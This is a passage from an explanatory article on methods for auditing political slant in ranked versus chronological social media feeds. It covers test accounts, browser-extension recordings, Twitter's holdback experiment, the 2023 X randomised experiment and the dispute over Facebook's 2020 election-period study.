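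Critics also object that passive accounts don't see what people see. Duskin's team replies that passive use is common, since the least active three quarters of Twitter users make a median of zero posts a month. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's volunteers saw more than 16.7 million posts and made about 112,000 likes and retweets, or one for every 150 posts. Even at that rate, someone who reads 30 posts a day produces about 70 likes and retweets a year, while a six-week-old passive test account has produced none.

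How much this matters depends on the platform. On X, Ye's accounts got feeds that matched their politics from follow lists alone. People rely much less on follow lists on TikTok. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) describes a pilot in which test accounts only watched partisan election videos. Even large numbers of these videos did not produce meaningful political personalisation, so the researchers had the accounts search for political channels instead.

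A language model can make test accounts more active. In the audit with 1,120 AI-run accounts on X, the researchers wrote 14 personas from US census data and the Pew Research Center's political typology, which sorts Americans into nine groups by their political values. They gave GPT-4o the persona and the text of each post, and its output determined whether the account liked the post, followed its author, read the replies or ignored it.

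The accounts were much more active than people. Their instructions encouraged them to act at least once every five posts, about 30 times as often as the French volunteers liked or retweeted, although the two counts don't include the same actions. The model's idea of a conservative or a progressive may also be a caricature. If GPT-4o likes more angry posts in the role of a conservative than real conservatives do, X will respond to those likes by showing more angry posts in the ranked feed, while the chronological feed changes only if the account follows new people. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* argues that the model's biases cancel out between accounts with the same persona. That holds when comparing ages, genders and locations, but not when comparing ranked and chronological feeds.

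An account that never clicks still sends signals through the time it spends on each post. Milli and colleagues report that in April 2023 Twitter's model predicted ten kinds of engagement, including staying on a post for at least two minutes. A test account stays on a post for as long as its script takes to process it. Auditors should therefore use the same delays for every political group, so that one group does not appear more interested just because its scripts run more slowly.

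Ranking reduced election posts or left them unchanged for Duskin's passive accounts, but the active, AI-run accounts saw 14.2% more political posts in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. The platform changed in the two years between the audits, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the accounts' behaviour. An auditor could test this by giving pairs of accounts the same follow list and visiting times, and having only one account in each pair like posts.

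A test account shows only how the system responds to a given kind of behaviour, not how common that behaviour is. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti recount, for example, that test accounts on YouTube that watched videos about conspiracy theories received more of them, but records of real browsing suggested that recommendations were not the main way people reached extreme content.

### How many friends and how many posts

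Auditors have mostly chosen the number of friends and the length of a visit by guesswork. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used their simulated platform to see how much these choices matter. One of their measures was the median age of the posts in each feed, in hours:

| Setting | Chronological | Ranked | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 friends | 2.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| Realistic numbers of friends | 0.8 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
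| First 10 posts | 0.4 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| First 50 posts | 1.1 | 4.5 | 3.4 |

Accounts with few friends understate the gap between ranked and chronological feeds. An account with 50 friends may have only a few dozen recent posts to choose from, so ranking and time order will pick many of the same ones. With 1,000 friends, time order fills the screen with posts from the last few minutes, while ranking picks from most of a day. The paper's discussion and the correlation it reports both support this, although one sentence based on that correlation warns that accounts with few friends may *overestimate* the gap.

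Short visits have the opposite effect and overstate the gap, because the feeds differ most at the top. An audit that uses accounts with few friends and makes short visits has both errors, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

Three quarters of Twitter users follow more than 150 accounts and a third follow more than 1,000, so the 2020 test accounts followed too few, at 55 to 59, while the several hundred followed by Duskin's accounts were realistic. The short follow lists in Ye's audit, with 14 accounts each, matter less because that audit examined posts from outside the follow list. It is better to save too many posts from each timeline than too few, because an auditor who saves 50 can also report the slant of the first 10 or 30, but can't later recover posts that weren't saved.

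The simulation supports these directions better than the sizes. It ranked posts only by predicted likes and retweets, left out strangers' posts and allowed each author one post per feed. A wide gap in post age gives ranking more room to change the political mix, but the mix may not change.

### Recording the feeds of real people

A browser extension can record the feeds of real users. Between 11 and 27 February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited US Twitter users through CloudResearch Connect, a website for paid online studies. Participants had to use Chrome, follow at least 50 accounts and visit Twitter at least a few times a week. Each installed an extension that opened the Twitter home page and copied the first ten posts of the ranked feed, covering the page as it did so to keep the participant from reading the posts early. At the same time, the researchers used Twitter's API to fetch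 the ten newest posts from accounts the participant followed.

Participants then answered questions about every post, with posts from the two feeds mixed in random order. They could take part up to four times, and 806 people produced 1,730 responses. On average, 2.35 of the ten posts appeared in both feeds. Shared posts cancel out when one feed's results are subtracted from the other's, so the difference between the feeds came from the other seven or eight posts in each.

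The preprint by Milli and colleagues gives these percentages for political posts, as the participants judged them:

| Share of political posts | Chronological | Ranked |
|---|---|---|
| From the participant's own side | 48% | 50% |
| From the other side | 11% | 16% |
| Moderate | 41% | 34% |
| Expressing anger | 52% | 62% |
| Hostile to the author's opponents | 38% | 46% |

Ranking increased exposure to the other side more than to participants' own side, and moderate posts made up less of the feed, so ranking did not confine people to their own side. Participants also rated the political posts in the ranked feed as more partisan, by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading ranked posts, they felt worse about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own, by 0.08. These are immediate reactions to single posts, and the researchers caution that they may not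 last.

The team also had GPT-4 label the posts, because participants might misread the tone of an opponent's post. The model's labels led to the same conclusions. The conclusions also held when the team used only the first five posts in each feed, which suggests that the results do not depend on the exact depth, at least near the top.

A single snapshot cannot show what people see over weeks. In the Twitter news experiment described earlier, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a browser extension on participants' computers for three weeks. They found that ranking favoured less extreme news sources. This does not contradict the February 2023 findings, because ranking can make partisan posts without news links more common and partisan news sites rarer.

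In France, the Horus programme has asked volunteers to donate their data since October 2022. Its browser add-on records every post that Twitter displays as they scroll, along with their likes and retweets. By January 2024, the programme had 2,258 installations and 739 active users. Of these methods, data donation comes closest to capturing what people actually see, and it provided the session lengths and post counts used above. A 2023 audit by Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi used such donations and found that ranking selected more emotional posts than chronological order did, as Milli and colleagues also report. But the add-on does not capture a feed the user leaves unopened, so researchers have to obtain the chronological baseline some other way.

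Researchers have also used browser extensions since the platform became X. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) captured the "For You" and "Following" feeds of 715 US users in September and October 2024. They examined which posts from followed accounts the ranking promoted. They scored each post for 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and personal security, rather than for political leaning. They then compared the order of values in each user's feed with the user's own order, on a scale from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical).

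Posts from followed accounts matched users' values moderately well, at 0.30 for both Democrats and Republicans. The values that ranking promoted matched poorly, at −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. A replication gave −0.20 and +0.04, so the difference between the parties is reliable, although the sign of the Republican figure is uncertain. Ranking can therefore serve one party's supporters worse than the other's even when the auditor leaves out posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. These figures don't measure slant, because people on the left and the right share many values.

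On Facebook, data donation has so far recovered the baseline better than the feed. For *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, 1,115 US users donated lists of the Pages and groups they followed. The researchers collected 193 million posts from a random tenth of those Pages and groups, covering 2012 to 2023, and found that about 18% of this potential exposure was political. They could not see which posts Facebook had shown to anyone. The collection also can't be repeated in the same way, because it relied on CrowdTangle, a Meta tool that supplied public posts until the company closed it in August 2024.

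### Who volunteers, and on what device

People who install a researcher's extension differ from typical users. In the February 2023 sample, 53% were aged 18 to 34 and 56% were Democrats, compared with 33% and 43% of Twitter users in a large 2020 election survey. Of those who agreed to take part, 18% never completed the data collection. Some changed their minds, but for others the extension failed, for example because Twitter was testing a different page design on them. The sample therefore under-represents users of experimental versions of the site.

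A politically lopsided sample can make ranking appear slanted even if it affects both camps equally. In the table above, the share of political posts from the participant's own side exceeded the share from the other side by 37 points in the chronological feed and by 34 points in the ranked feed, so ranking moved the average feed 3 points towards the participant's opponents. If it did so equally for both camps, left-leaning users' feeds would move 3 points to the right and right-leaning users' feeds 3 points to the left, and the average shift in a balanced sample would be zero. But about 77% of these participants leaned left, so the average shift would be 1.6 points to the right.

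Auditors can prevent this by reporting each camp separately or by giving both equal weight. Efstratiou's reanalysis matched every right-leaning participant with a similar left-leaning one and still found that right-leaning accounts gained from ranking. Epstein's team set quotas for party, gender and ethnicity when recruiting. Neither method corrects for unmeasured differences. People who distrust universities, for example, may be less willing to install a university's software, and they may also use X differently from others in their party.

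Browser extensions of this kind also miss what people read in the phone app. Someone who scrolls through the app several times a day may open the website only to write a long reply, and the extension would record that unusual visit as if it were normal. Phone use can also distort the desktop recording. If X shows someone the top 30 ranked posts on the phone at lunch and then filters them out, the extension will record the next-best 30 that evening. The chronological feed may still contain all the posts, so the comparison would understate how far ranking departs from time order. Auditors can ask volunteers how they usually use X and check whether the slant differs for people who mostly use a computer.

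### Follow lists that ranking helped to write

Lum and Lazovich simulated how past ranking shapes follow lists and so changes the chronological feed. This problem affects every comparison of two feeds from an established account, and Milli and colleagues list it as a limitation of their audit.

Suppose a user chose 160 accounts independently, half on each side, and found another 40 through the ranked feed, 30 of them on the right. If all 200 post equally often, the chronological feed is 55% right-leaning. If the ranked feed is 60% right-leaning, an auditor who compares the two will report a slant of 5 points. Compared with the 160 accounts the user chose independently, which are 50% right-leaning, the slant would be 10 points.

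With test accounts, the auditor can take the follow lists from outside the platform and keep them fixed. The AI-run accounts relied on X's recommendations, so their follow lists were neither independent of the platform nor fixed. In Duskin's audit, half of the accounts grew through Twitter's suggestions and half through friends' retweets, which is a useful contrast. But the researchers treated the growth method as background variation in their model, and the paper's main results do not compare the two groups.

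The auditor cannot undo the years of recommendations that volunteers have already received, but a browser extension that runs for months can record which authors each volunteer first saw in the ranked feed and later followed. The auditor can then calculate the slant with and without those authors in the baseline.

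## Assigning people at random to a ranked or chronological feed

Two feeds recorded from one account share a follow list, so comparing them doesn't measure any effect ranking has already had on that list. Random assignment avoids this problem because the group given a ranked feed and the group given a chronological one start out alike on average, and their follow lists, habits and opinions can then diverge. Researchers can also survey both groups' political views at the end. Twitter ran such an experiment on its own users from 2016, academics working with Meta ran one on Facebook and Instagram in 2020, and another team ran one on X in 2023 without the platform's help.

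### Twitter's holdback group

Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, and from June of that year it kept a random 1% of accounts worldwide on the old chronological feed as an experiment. A random 4%, which got the ranked feed like everyone else, served as the comparison group. New accounts entered the two groups at random when created, and every account stayed in its group permanently. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, by Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, compares what the two groups saw between 1 April and 15 August 2020.

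Twitter still personalised the holdback group's search results, trends, notifications and suggested accounts, so the experiment tests only the ranking of the home timeline. People in the 4% sample could switch to newest-first on their phones, although the setting reverted after a period of inactivity. The researchers kept everyone in this sample in the ranked group whichever setting they chose, so the measured difference between the groups is slightly smaller than the difference between the two feeds.

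For the political comparison, the researchers identified 3,634 accounts of national legislators in Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. They included original posts, replies and quote posts but left out plain reposts, because when several legislators repost the same thing, it is unclear which of them to attribute it to.

### The amplification ratio

The measure starts from reach, the number of different people who saw at least one post from a set. A person counted as having seen a post if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. For each day and country, the researchers calculated

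amplification = (reach per user with ranking / reach per user without ranking) − 1.

The ranked sample is four times the size of the holdback group. So if 8,000 people in the ranked sample and 1,000 in the holdback group see something from a party on a given day, the ratio is 8,000 / (4 × 1,000) = 2, and amplification is 100%. Amplification of 0% means the party reaches the same proportion of each group. The published formula adds small constants to avoid dividing by zero, but they barely matter with audiences this large. The researchers then averaged the daily figures.

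"Per user" here means per account assigned to the group, whether or not its owner opened Twitter that day. If ranking makes people open the app more often, the reach of almost everything rises, so an amplification of 100% doesn't show that ranking singled out politicians. Extra visits matter less when comparing two parties in the same country, because they should raise the reach of both.

Other audits of Twitter use the word "amplification" for different calculations. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* compares the posts on a volunteer's screen with everything the volunteer's friends published. Suppose friends published 100 posts and 30 of them appeared. If conservative friends published 20 of the 100 and 9 of those appeared, their amplification is 9 / (20 × 0.3) − 1, or 50%. Under this formula, some friends can gain only if others lose. *County-level Algorithmic Audit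 of Racial Bias in Twitter's Home Timeline* (2022), which covers nine days in September 2021, has no unranked baseline. It divides each author's impressions by the product of their follower count and number of posts, and calls an author amplified if the result is above the US median. About half of all authors count as amplified under that definition, however posts are ranked.

### Why parties differed but politicians did not

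Ranking increased the reach of every party in the seven countries, in some cases by more than 200%. In six of them, the largest mainstream party on the right gained significantly more than its counterpart on the left; in Germany, there was no significant difference. The gap was widest in Canada, where ranking amplified the Liberals by 43% and the Conservatives by 167%. In the United Kingdom, it amplified Labour by 112% and the Conservatives by 176%.

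Ranking multiplied the Canadian Conservatives' reach by 2.67 and the Liberals' by 1.43. If both parties had reached the same number of people without ranking, the Conservatives would have reached 87% more people than the Liberals with it. The same calculation for the United Kingdom gives a Conservative lead of 30%.

The results stayed much the same when Huszár and colleagues removed the British and Canadian prime ministers, senior ministers and leading opposition figures. Being in government did not explain the results either, since the British Conservatives were in power and the Canadian Conservatives were not. Parties on the far left and far right generally gained less than moderate parties in the same country. For news outlets, the results depended on whose bias ratings the researchers used.

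The researchers then calculated amplification for individual politicians. It varied within parties from below zero to about 400%, but in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, they found no statistically significant link between a politician's party and amplification. A party as a whole can evidently be amplified more than its rival even when its members, measured individually, are not.

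Reach counts each person once, so a party's reach depends on how much its politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, the ranked and unranked groups are the same size, and ranking doubles every politician's reach. A party's reach then doubles only if the overlap between its two politicians' audiences also doubles.

| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Each politician's reach, unranked | 10 | 10 |
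| Party's reach, unranked | 10 (both reach the same people) | 10 (both reach the same people) |
| Each politician's reach, ranked | 20 | 20 |
| Party's reach, ranked | 20 (both reach the same people) | 40 (no one sees both) |
| Amplification of each politician | 100% | 100% |
| Amplification of the party | 100% | 300% |

Both calculations are correct. An auditor needs the group figure to know how many citizens hear from a party at all, and the individual figures to know whether a typical legislator is better off in one party than another. An audit that reports only one can leave readers with the wrong answer to the other question.

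Overlap may not be the whole explanation. The individual comparison gives a backbencher the same weight as a party leader, whereas accounts with large audiences dominate the group figure. A non-significant result also doesn't show that the parties are amplified equally, because a moderate difference between them is hard to detect when amplification within one party ranges from below zero to 400%.

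Bouchaud and Ramaciotti object that the Twitter team pooled all the users in each country instead of grouping them by their own politics. Their French simulation had shown that pooling can hide different effects on different political camps. The Twitter result can therefore be true of a country's users as a whole without describing the effect on its left-wing users, for example.

### When reach and impressions disagree

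Reach doesn't measure how many posts each person sees. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people. In the chronological group, 10 people each see five posts from a party, for a reach of 10 and 50 impressions. In the ranked group, 30 people each see one post, for a reach of 30 and 30 impressions. Ranking has amplified the party by 200% as measured by reach, but cut its exposure by 40% as measured by impressions.

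This could easily happen on a real platform. If a politician posts often, a chronological feed shows the posts one after another to whoever is online. A ranked feed can keep showing the most popular of those posts for most of a day and leave out the rest, so more people see at least one post but each person sees fewer of them.

If people read the same number of posts under both systems, one party can gain impressions only if other accounts lose them. But every party's reach can rise at once if ranking shows each author to more people while showing each person fewer of that author's posts. The large positive figures for all parties in 2020 are therefore no evidence that politics took up more of the ranked feed. They also don't measure the feed's slant, which depends on each side's share of the posts people saw. Outsiders could not recalculate the results with impressions, because the data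 Twitter offered other researchers on request contained only amplification percentages and daily audience counts.

### Spillover, and a treatment that kept changing

Social media users affect one another, whereas a medical trial relies on one patient's pill having no effect on another patient. Only 1% of accounts were in the holdback group, so nearly everyone its members followed had a ranked feed and could repost posts from it.

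Huszár and colleagues acknowledge that this spillover prevents an unbiased estimate of the effect of ranking. They expect it to make the two groups more alike, so their figures probably understate the true effect. This reasoning is sound for any one party, but not for the gap between two parties. Suppose both parties would reach 10 people per thousand if nobody on Twitter had ranking, and ranking doubles that to 20. One party's supporters repost a little and the other's repost a lot, so the parties reach 12 and 16 people per thousand in the holdback group. The measured amplification is then 67% for the first party and 25% for the second. Both figures are below the true 100%, and the difference between them comes entirely from reposting.

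Statistical methods such as assigning whole clusters of connected users to the same feed can reduce this problem, but the Twitter team judged that corrections would not guarantee an unbiased answer in such a complex system. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues more broadly that randomised trials suit outcomes for separate individuals but not collective outcomes, such as the polarisation of a society. If everyone lost ranking at once, politicians and newspapers would change what they post, and comparing individuals on a platform that still has ranking cannot capture that change.

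Recording both feeds from one account doesn't remove spillover either. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* adapts Twitter's ratio to paired feeds and notes that an account's activity in one feed may change what the platform shows it in the other.

As a second limitation, Huszár and colleagues state that the ranked feed changed over the years, partly because of the experiment. Twitter used differences between the groups to improve its ranking. Twitter did not train its models on the holdback group's data, but its engineers routinely tested predictions on that group and considered the results when deciding which features to release. The figures therefore describe the ranking of spring and summer 2020, after four years of such adjustments.

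Readers also have to trust the company to some extent. Five of the six researchers had worked on the project at Twitter, and the sixth was a paid consultant. Twitter's policy, investor relations, legal and communications teams reviewed the paper before submission. The researchers say the reviewers asked for no substantial changes, but Twitter could have blocked publication. The result was somewhat inconvenient for the company, which makes selective reporting a less likely explanation for it.

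### X in 2023: what ranking added and removed

Outsiders cannot create a holdback group, but in 2023 X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov, assigned each of them at random to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it. Participants joined in July 2023 and answered a final survey about seven weeks later, in August or September. Of the 6,043 who completed the first survey, 4,965 completed the final one.

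Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of switching ranking on for the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, and the effect of switching it off for the 3,759 who began on the ranked feed.

The main evidence on what the feeds contained comes from a browser extension, not from comparing the random groups. Some participants installed the extension, which saved the first 100 posts of both feeds from their account. At the start 784 people ran it, and at the end 599 did. This part of the research is a paired-feed audit like those in the previous section and has the same drawbacks, including its reliance on volunteers who used a desktop computer.

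| Type of post | Chronological | Ranked | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 46.5% | 50.2% | +3.9 |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% | +2.9 |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% | +1.0 |
| By political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% | +5.9 |
| By news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% | −15.5 |
| By entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% | +9.1 |

The changes in the last column come from a statistical model that compares each person's feeds with each other, so they differ a little from simple subtraction.

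Ranking increased conservative posts by a fifth and liberal posts by 3%. The conservative share of political posts rose by 2.5 percentage points, from about 31%. Liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones by almost two to one in the ranked feed, which is unsurprising because the sample had more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. The ranked feed was therefore to the right of the chronological feed but still to the left of an even split.

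The lopsided sample does not explain the rightward slant. Under ranking, the conservative share of political posts rose from 5.4% to 9.3% in Democrats' feeds and from 52.4% to 54.2% in the feeds of Republicans and independents. If ranking had only made the two groups' feeds more alike, the share in the second group would have fallen. Among posts by activists, however, ranking favoured each group's own side.

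By far the largest change in the table is the loss of more than half the posts by news outlets. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues studied a separate group of volunteers and also found that news outlets lost the most from ranking, which supports this result.

### X in 2023: what happened to people's views

The evidence on attitudes does come from the random groups. The next table covers the people who began on the chronological feed.

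| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues important to Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) |
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) |
| Followed any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) |

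Each difference is statistically significant, but the intervals are wide. The true effect on views of the Trump investigations, for instance, could be less than one point or as much as ten. With so many survey questions, some were also likely to show a difference by chance. To guard against this, Gauthier's team combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index, which moved 0.12 standard deviations (0.04 to 0.21) in a conservative direction. Participants' party allegiance and their feelings towards the other party did not change detectably.

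Switching ranking off did not reverse the shift seen when it was switched on. Among people who began on the ranked feed, the index differed by 0.02 standard deviations between those who switched and those who stayed. This group was three times as large as the one that began on the chronological feed, so a small sample can't explain the result. The reported p-value implies a confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to +0.06, which excludes a reversal of the 0.12 shift.

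The researchers' explanation is that ranking changed whom people followed. Participants who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative accounts, particularly those of activists, while their following of liberal accounts did not change significantly. Browser extension data from the end of the experiment showed that conservative accounts' share of posts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher (2.6 to 15.5) for people who had spent seven weeks on the ranked feed than for people who had not. Lum and Lazovich had shown in a simulation that ranking could tilt the chronological baseline in this way, and this experiment found the same effect in real users.

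The claim that people keep their new follows after leaving the ranked feed is more of an inference, because nobody in the experiment switched ranking on and later off. The evidence is that long-standing users of the ranked feed who switched it off still followed much the same kinds of accounts as those who stayed on it. Users who began on the chronological feed were older, more educated, more often white and keener on hard news than these long-standing users of the ranked feed. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted each group to resemble the other, but they concede that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could influence both which feed people choose and how they react to a new one.

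The random assignment supports the claim that seven weeks on the ranked feed changed people's minds, but it doesn't establish that conservative posts caused the change. The same people also saw far fewer news reports, more entertainment and more activists of both sides, and any of these could have contributed. Democrats' views hardly changed, although their feeds had gained conservative posts too. Gauthier and colleagues read this as a sign that the posts persuade people who are already receptive, but say their sample is too small to compare subgroups reliably.

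An experiment can isolate the effect of one feature of a feed by changing only that feature. The Decoder's *study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* describes such an experiment on 1,256 US users of X in the summer of 2024. Without help from X, the researchers altered the feeds in real time to change how prominently posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes and partisan hostility appeared. Participants' feelings towards the other party changed. This is much better evidence about the effect of hostile posts than the 2023 experiment could provide, but it is little evidence of how many such posts X's own ranking delivers.

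### How far the X result reaches

In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), four academics praised the quality of the research but disagreed somewhat about its meaning. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist in Rome, argued that the effects seem to come from greater engagement rather than direct ideological persuasion. The experiment cannot really separate the two, since a post has to hold people's attention before it can persuade them. Ramón Salaverría, a professor of journalism, said that a similar shift in other countries was still only a hypothesis. Celia Díaz Catalán, of the Complutense University of Madrid, pointed out that the participants already used X often, so the results do not show how ranking would affect a newcomer.

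Gauthier and colleagues list further limits. For most participants, they had to rely on self-reports of whether people stayed on the assigned feed, and 85% said they did always or most of the time. The researchers could check those who ran the extension, and 89% of them were on the right feed. About a fifth of participants dropped out before the final survey, at almost identical rates in the two groups, and the team's tests suggest that dropout did not produce the results. X could also have changed its ranking during the seven weeks without telling anyone. The experiment ended in September 2023, so its results may not apply to the feed of late 2026.

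Seven weeks may also be an unrepresentative period. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a simulation to estimate how a chronological feed affects engagement. On average, the chronological feed reduced retweets by 1.5 per user, which is consistent with the X experiment, where ranking increased engagement. But in about a third of the simulated months, the chronological feed increased engagement. The simulation did not model political opinions, and its users could see only accounts they had retweeted before, so it does not replicate the experiment. Still, its results suggest that anyone repeating the experiment should spread the assignment over several periods rather than run one larger wave.

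### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Guess and colleagues (2023) ran their experiment with Meta from 24 September to 23 December 2020, on either side of the US presidential election. They moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed and left a second group on the usual ranked one. The people on the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, they also saw 15.2% more political content, 68.8% more content from untrustworthy sources, and more from moderate friends and ideologically mixed sources. Their political attitudes did not change substantially, a result that Thorp and Vinson (2024), in *Context matters in social media*, say surprised many observers. (Thorp and Vinson edit *Science*, which published the paper.)

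An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain saw the 2024 experiment with hostile posts on X as a direct challenge to the Facebook result. Both results can be right, because a chronological feed changes many things at once and some of the effects may cancel out. On Facebook, it brought more political and untrustworthy content but also more moderate sources. The Facebook result also agrees with the part of the 2023 X experiment that took people off ranking, as Guess's team did on Facebook. Neither found a detectable effect on attitudes. The Facebook experiment did not test how ranking affects people who have never had it.

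Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues raised a different objection in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024). Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking, designed to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. The ranked group therefore did not have Facebook's normal ranking for much of the experiment, and the paper on the experiment did not report the changes. Readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's everyday ranking protects people from misinformation.

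To estimate the size of the problem, Bagchi's team used a separate Meta dataset of how often users viewed links to more than a thousand news sources. Between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021, the untrustworthy share of news views was about 24% lower than in the surrounding months. Guess and colleagues found that this share was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, which is equivalent to the 68.8% increase from the ranked feed to the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the temporary changes could account for a considerable part of that difference.

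For a rough estimate, suppose the changes caused the entire 24% drop, started on 3 November and had no effect on the chronological feed. They would then have covered 51 of the experiment's 91 days and lowered the ranked feed's untrustworthy share by about 13% on average. Without them, that share would have been about 32% below the chronological feed's instead of 41%. If the changes had covered all 91 days, removing their effect would leave a gap of about 22%. On these assumptions, ranking still reduced untrustworthy content, but by noticeably less than the paper reported.

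The assumptions don't clearly favor either side. The 24% drop comes from comparing one period with others, so the end of the campaign may have contributed to it, while a surge of false stories about the election may have hidden part of the changes' effect. Bagchi's team used Media Bias Fact Check's ratings of websites to define untrustworthy content, while Guess's team counted any post by a user with two or more reports. The public does not know exactly when most of the 63 changes began or what each one did.

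In their reply, Guess and colleagues stood by their conclusions. According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, they stressed that they had compared the chronological feed with the ranking Facebook used at the time, and that their paper had warned that changes to the ranking could affect the interpretation. This is a fair defence of the paper's narrow claim, but it concedes the critics' main point that the result may not hold for Facebook's ranking in an ordinary month.

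The two sides also disagreed about disclosure. Meta told Thorp that it had been open about the emergency measures. Michael Wagner, appointed by the project as an independent observer, said Facebook had announced them publicly but the researchers had not discussed them much. Meta funded the research and supplied 12 of the co-authors, although Courthouse News reports that the company had no right to approve the paper before publication. In December 2024, *Science* published a correction, Guess (2024), *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, which is worth consulting before citing the paper's figures.

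The dispute is about the trustworthiness of sources, but it also bears on political slant. González-Bailón's team found that most of the stories fact-checkers rated false on Facebook in those months circulated in a part of the site with an almost entirely conservative audience. Measures against untrustworthy sources would therefore have moved the ranked feed to the left while they lasted. Facebook has also changed its ranking since then. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* describes a 2021 update that explicitly reduced the visibility of political and civic news.

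Guess and colleagues registered their plans before the experiment began, but platforms do not do the same for changes to their ranking. Researchers can partly protect against such changes by recording both groups' feeds every week and estimating the effect separately for each week. If the gap between the groups jumps suddenly, the platform has probably changed something, and the researchers can report separate results for the periods before and after the jump.

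## Explaining why a feed leans one way

When Twitter announced the results of its holdback experiment in 2021, it said it had identified what its ranking amplified but not why. It distinguished preferential treatment built into the algorithm, which it considered a problem, from the effects of how people interact with the algorithm. An auditor needs finer distinctions, because at least four kinds of cause can produce the same measured slant.

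| Cause | Hypothetical example | What an auditor would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that refers to politics | The code raises the scores of one party's posts | Posts that differ only in party get different exposure |
| A rule that rewards behaviour more common on one side | The code favours posts that provoke arguments, and one side writes more of them | The gap shrinks when the auditor compares posts that behave alike |
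| Users' own tastes, learned by the model | People like posts from their own side | Each camp's feed moves towards that camp |
| Special treatment of particular accounts | Engineers boost the owner's posts | The slant shrinks when the auditor removes a few accounts |

A feed's slant can have several of these causes at once, and the causes overlap. For example, ranking posts by predicted replies reflects users' tastes and also rewards posting that draws replies.

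### How a ranking system blind to politics can favour one side

Suppose a ranking system has no information about politics. It shows users 30% of agitating posts, meaning posts that stir up conflict, and 10% of all others. If 30% of right-leaning posts and 22% of left-leaning posts are agitating, the system shows

right: 0.30 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 16.0%

left: 0.22 × 0.30 + 0.78 × 0.10 = 14.4%.

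Right-leaning posts are therefore 11% more likely to appear, even though the system treats agitating posts from the left and the right the same way.

The display rates are invented, but the shares of agitating posts are the averages that Efstratiou and colleagues found for right-leaning and left-leaning accounts on Twitter in February 2023. With those shares, even a system that showed nothing but agitating posts would make right-leaning posts only 36% more likely to appear than left-leaning ones (30 divided by 22). If an auditor measures a larger gap, something other than agitation must be contributing.

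It is hard to predict from a platform's published weights which posts its ranking system will favour. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, rebuilt X's 2023 ranking system and ran it in a simulation based on posts from the 2024 US election. The system weighted predicted replies at 13.5, reposts at 1 and likes at 0.5. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of engagement for posts linking to low-credibility sites and 46.4% for posts linking to high-credibility sites, so the heavy weight on replies would not necessarily help unreliable posts, even if it rewards arguments.

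Changing the weights did little to reduce the exposure gap between more and less credible posts, and sometimes widened it. Holding back posts until the model predicted enough replies and quotes did reduce it. This research concerns credibility rather than political leaning, but an auditor could test a suspected cause of slant the same way, by changing one rule in a simulation and leaving the others unchanged.

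### The Twitter gap that disappeared after adjustment

Efstratiou's team examined why right-leaning accounts gained exposure in the February 2023 feeds. The next table compares the accounts in participants' ranked feeds with the accounts they followed. A positive figure means accounts of that leaning appeared more often than expected from the follow lists.

| Participants | Left-leaning accounts | Neutral accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
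|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | −13.6% | −2.3% | +104.9% |
| Independents | −19.8% | −1.9% | +31.1% |
| Republicans | −27.7% | −10.5% | +12.6% |

To explain the pattern, the researchers took the 2,667 accounts that at least three of their 376 matched participants followed, and counted how many more or fewer participants saw each account in the ranked feed than in the chronological feed. They then used a multiple regression, which estimates how each characteristic relates to that change while holding the others constant. The characteristics included the account's leaning, followers and verification, the proportions of its posts that were political and that were agitating, and its use of links and pictures. They also included whether Elon Musk had replied to or reposted the account since buying Twitter in October 2022.

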